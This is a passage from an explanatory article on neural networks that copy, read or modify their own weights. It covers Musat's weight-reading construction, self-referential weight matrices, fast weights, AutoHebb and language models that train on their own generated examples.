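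Here the replicator includes the training code, which answers part of the objection. But the program starts by reading its own text, so it could save that text to a file without training anything. Schmidgall concedes that computers can easily copy memory, but argues that copying through a trained network is useful for studying evolution and self-repair. The network's weights also aren't passed on, because each generation learns new ones.

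Every replicator depends on something outside itself. A Python quine needs an interpreter, and von Neumann's automaton needs a grid whose cells follow his rules. The interpreter runs any Python program and the grid supports a very large class of machines, but the random layer and the list of positions in Chang and Lipson's design exist only to support one network. The claim that a replicator copies itself is stronger when its environment has to contain less that is specific to that replicator.

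### Reading a matrix out of the weights

Chang and Lipson's network has to learn a function whose values equal its weights. A network can also be wired so that its ordinary calculation reveals some of its weights directly. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) constructs such a network by hand, using a looped design that applies the same weights to its internal state repeatedly until it halts.

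The network's weights include a $b \times b$ table $W$ of zeros and ones. Its state includes two pointers, each a list of $b$ numbers with a single 1. The column pointer $c$ marks a column of $W$, and the row pointer $r$ marks a row.

1. It multiplies $W$ by $c$, which gives the marked column of $W$.
2. In every row $i$, it adds $r_i$, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0.
3. It adds up the results and outputs the sum.

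In the marked row, adding 1 and subtracting 1 cancel out, so the entry of $W$ remains. In every other row, subtracting 1 from a 0 or a 1 gives −1 or 0, neither of which is positive, so the result is 0. The sum is therefore the entry in the marked row and column.

For example, let the rows of $W$ be (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Pass | Row and column | Column of $W$ | After step 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
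| 1 | 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |

The output 1, 0, 1, 1 is the table $W$, row by row. During each pass the network also moves the column pointer one place. After the last column it moves to the next row, and after the last row it halts.

The network needs at most $11b + 10$ non-zero weights besides those in $W$. Reading an entry takes $3b$ of them, moving the column pointer $3b$, and moving the row pointer $5b$. The other ten start the network, clear the previous entry and handle the output. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, 11,010 extra weights are enough to output all million entries in a million passes.

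The network has only partial self-access, because it doesn't output the $11b + 10$ weights that do the reading. It resembles the failed Python quine that output its data but not the line that stored it.

Musat shows that the table can also hold an encoded program. A looped transformer, a network of the kind used in language models, first writes the table's contents into its working memory, then decodes the program and runs it by simulating a Turing machine. For a program of one million bits, the construction uses a table with 2,518 rows and columns that contains about 375,000 ones, plus fewer than 28,000 weights to read it. Other weights do the decoding and simulation, and their number hardly depends on the program.

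Combining this with the recursion theorem gives a network with full self-access. Musat's construction mechanically turns the text of a program into the weights of a network that runs it. By the recursion theorem, some program obtains its own text, applies this construction to it and outputs the resulting weights. The network that runs this program therefore outputs all of its own weights, including those of the reading circuit.

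Somebody can construct such a network, but there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce its pointers and reading circuit. A language model without them can't look up a particular weight.

### Networks that change their weights as they run

Most networks keep the same weights after training. Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a network that can read and change all its weights while it runs. The network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its activity back into itself at each step.

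Each connection has an address. Some of the network's outputs give the address of a weight to read, and that weight's value comes back as an input. Other outputs give the address of a weight to change and the size of the change. Other inputs give the network's errors. An address needs about $\log_2 n$ outputs for a network with $n$ connections, so 20 outputs are enough to address a million connections. The network can also change the weights that it uses for reading and changing weights.

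Gradient descent sets the initial weights. The wiring, the addresses and the way an output becomes a weight change stay fixed. Training this network takes a lot of computation, because the work for each step grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$, and it can easily get stuck in poor solutions. Schmidhuber aimed to show that such a network is possible.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replaced the addresses with a rule that changes the whole weight matrix at once. The network multiplies its input $x$ by its weight matrix $W$, and the result contains four things: the ordinary output $y$, two lists of numbers $k$ and $q$, and a learning rate $\beta$. Leaving out the functions that keep the numbers within range, the update is

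$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \beta\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

Here $Wk$ and $Wq$ are the network's current responses to $k$ and $q$. The update makes the response to $k$ more like the response to $q$. For example, if $k$ is (1, 0), $q$ is (0, 1) and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first column of $W$ moves halfway towards the second. Because $W$ also produces $k$, $q$ and $\beta$, the update affects how the network makes later updates.

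This rule also avoids the size problem. If the network has 50 inputs and 10 ordinary outputs, $W$ has 111 rows (10 for $y$, 50 each for $k$ and $q$, and one for $\beta$) and 5,550 weights. The network can change all of them by outputting only 101 extra numbers. However, it can't make arbitrary changes in one step, because every column of $W$ has to change by a multiple of the same list, $Wq - Wk$.

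Pedersen and colleagues report that these networks adapted quickly when tasks changed, both when learning from a few examples and when learning from rewards. Gradient descent trains only the initial $W$, and the update rule never changes. The network can't switch to a better rule, although it may be able to imitate one by producing suitable values of $k$, $q$ and $\beta$.

In other networks, only some of the weights change. In a fast weight programmer, one network changes the weights of another as the second processes a sequence. Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that training sets the programmer's weights, which then stay fixed, while the fast weights serve as short-term memory. The fast weights are closely related to the memory that a transformer builds up as it processes a text.

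Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, designed a network that controls its own learning with a single number. After each answer, a small control network receives the activity of the main network's last layer and a signal for whether the answer was right. It outputs a number $m$, and the changeable weights $P$ between two layers become

$$P_{\text{new}} = \lambda P + \eta\, m\, h_2 h_1^{\top},$$

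where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the activities of the two layers. A weight therefore changes most when the units at both ends are strongly active, and $m$ determines how strongly and in which direction. The constants $\lambda$ and $\eta$ control how fast old changes fade and how large new ones are.

One test used eight items with a hidden ranking. The network saw only neighbouring pairs, such as A with B or B with C, and had to infer the order of other pairs, such as A and C, while $P$ stayed frozen. It did better than popular learning methods. But $P$ starts at zero for each new set of items. Everything else, including the control network, stays as gradient descent left it after many practice rounds, so the network can control when it learns but can't change its learning method.

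### Language models that train on their own output

A large language model has far too many weights to write out new values for all of them. But it can write a few pages of training examples, and a training program can use them to adjust every weight.

Ren and colleagues distinguish three sources of material for such updates:

- examples that the model generates,
- the model's own judgements of outputs,
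- experience from acting in an environment.

For instance, a model might write many solutions to a set of programming problems, and a separate program might run the solutions and keep those that pass the tests. Training the model on these solutions makes it more likely to write similar ones. The updated model can then write the next batch of solutions.

This is a much weaker form of self-modification than Irie and colleagues' rule. The model produces only text, and gradient descent determines how that text changes the weights. The model doesn't read its weights, and the architecture, the training program and usually the rule for choosing examples stay the same. Systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine instead edit the code around a language model whose weights never change. Ren and colleagues consider changes to the weights slower but more stable, and useful across many tasks. Changes to the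 surrounding code are faster and easier to undo.

They report growing evidence of substantial gains from self-improving agents, but the evidence covers both kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from updating the weights. How far the gains can go also depends on their source. The model gets new information if tests or an environment check the examples, but it may reinforce its own mistakes if it relies on its own judgement.

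Earlier self-modifying systems had similar trouble with evaluation. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm, which undoes a system's earlier changes to itself unless they have led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. The algorithm needs a reliable measure of reward and a record of the old settings. Saving a language model's old weights is easy, so the harder part is measuring whether the new ones are better.
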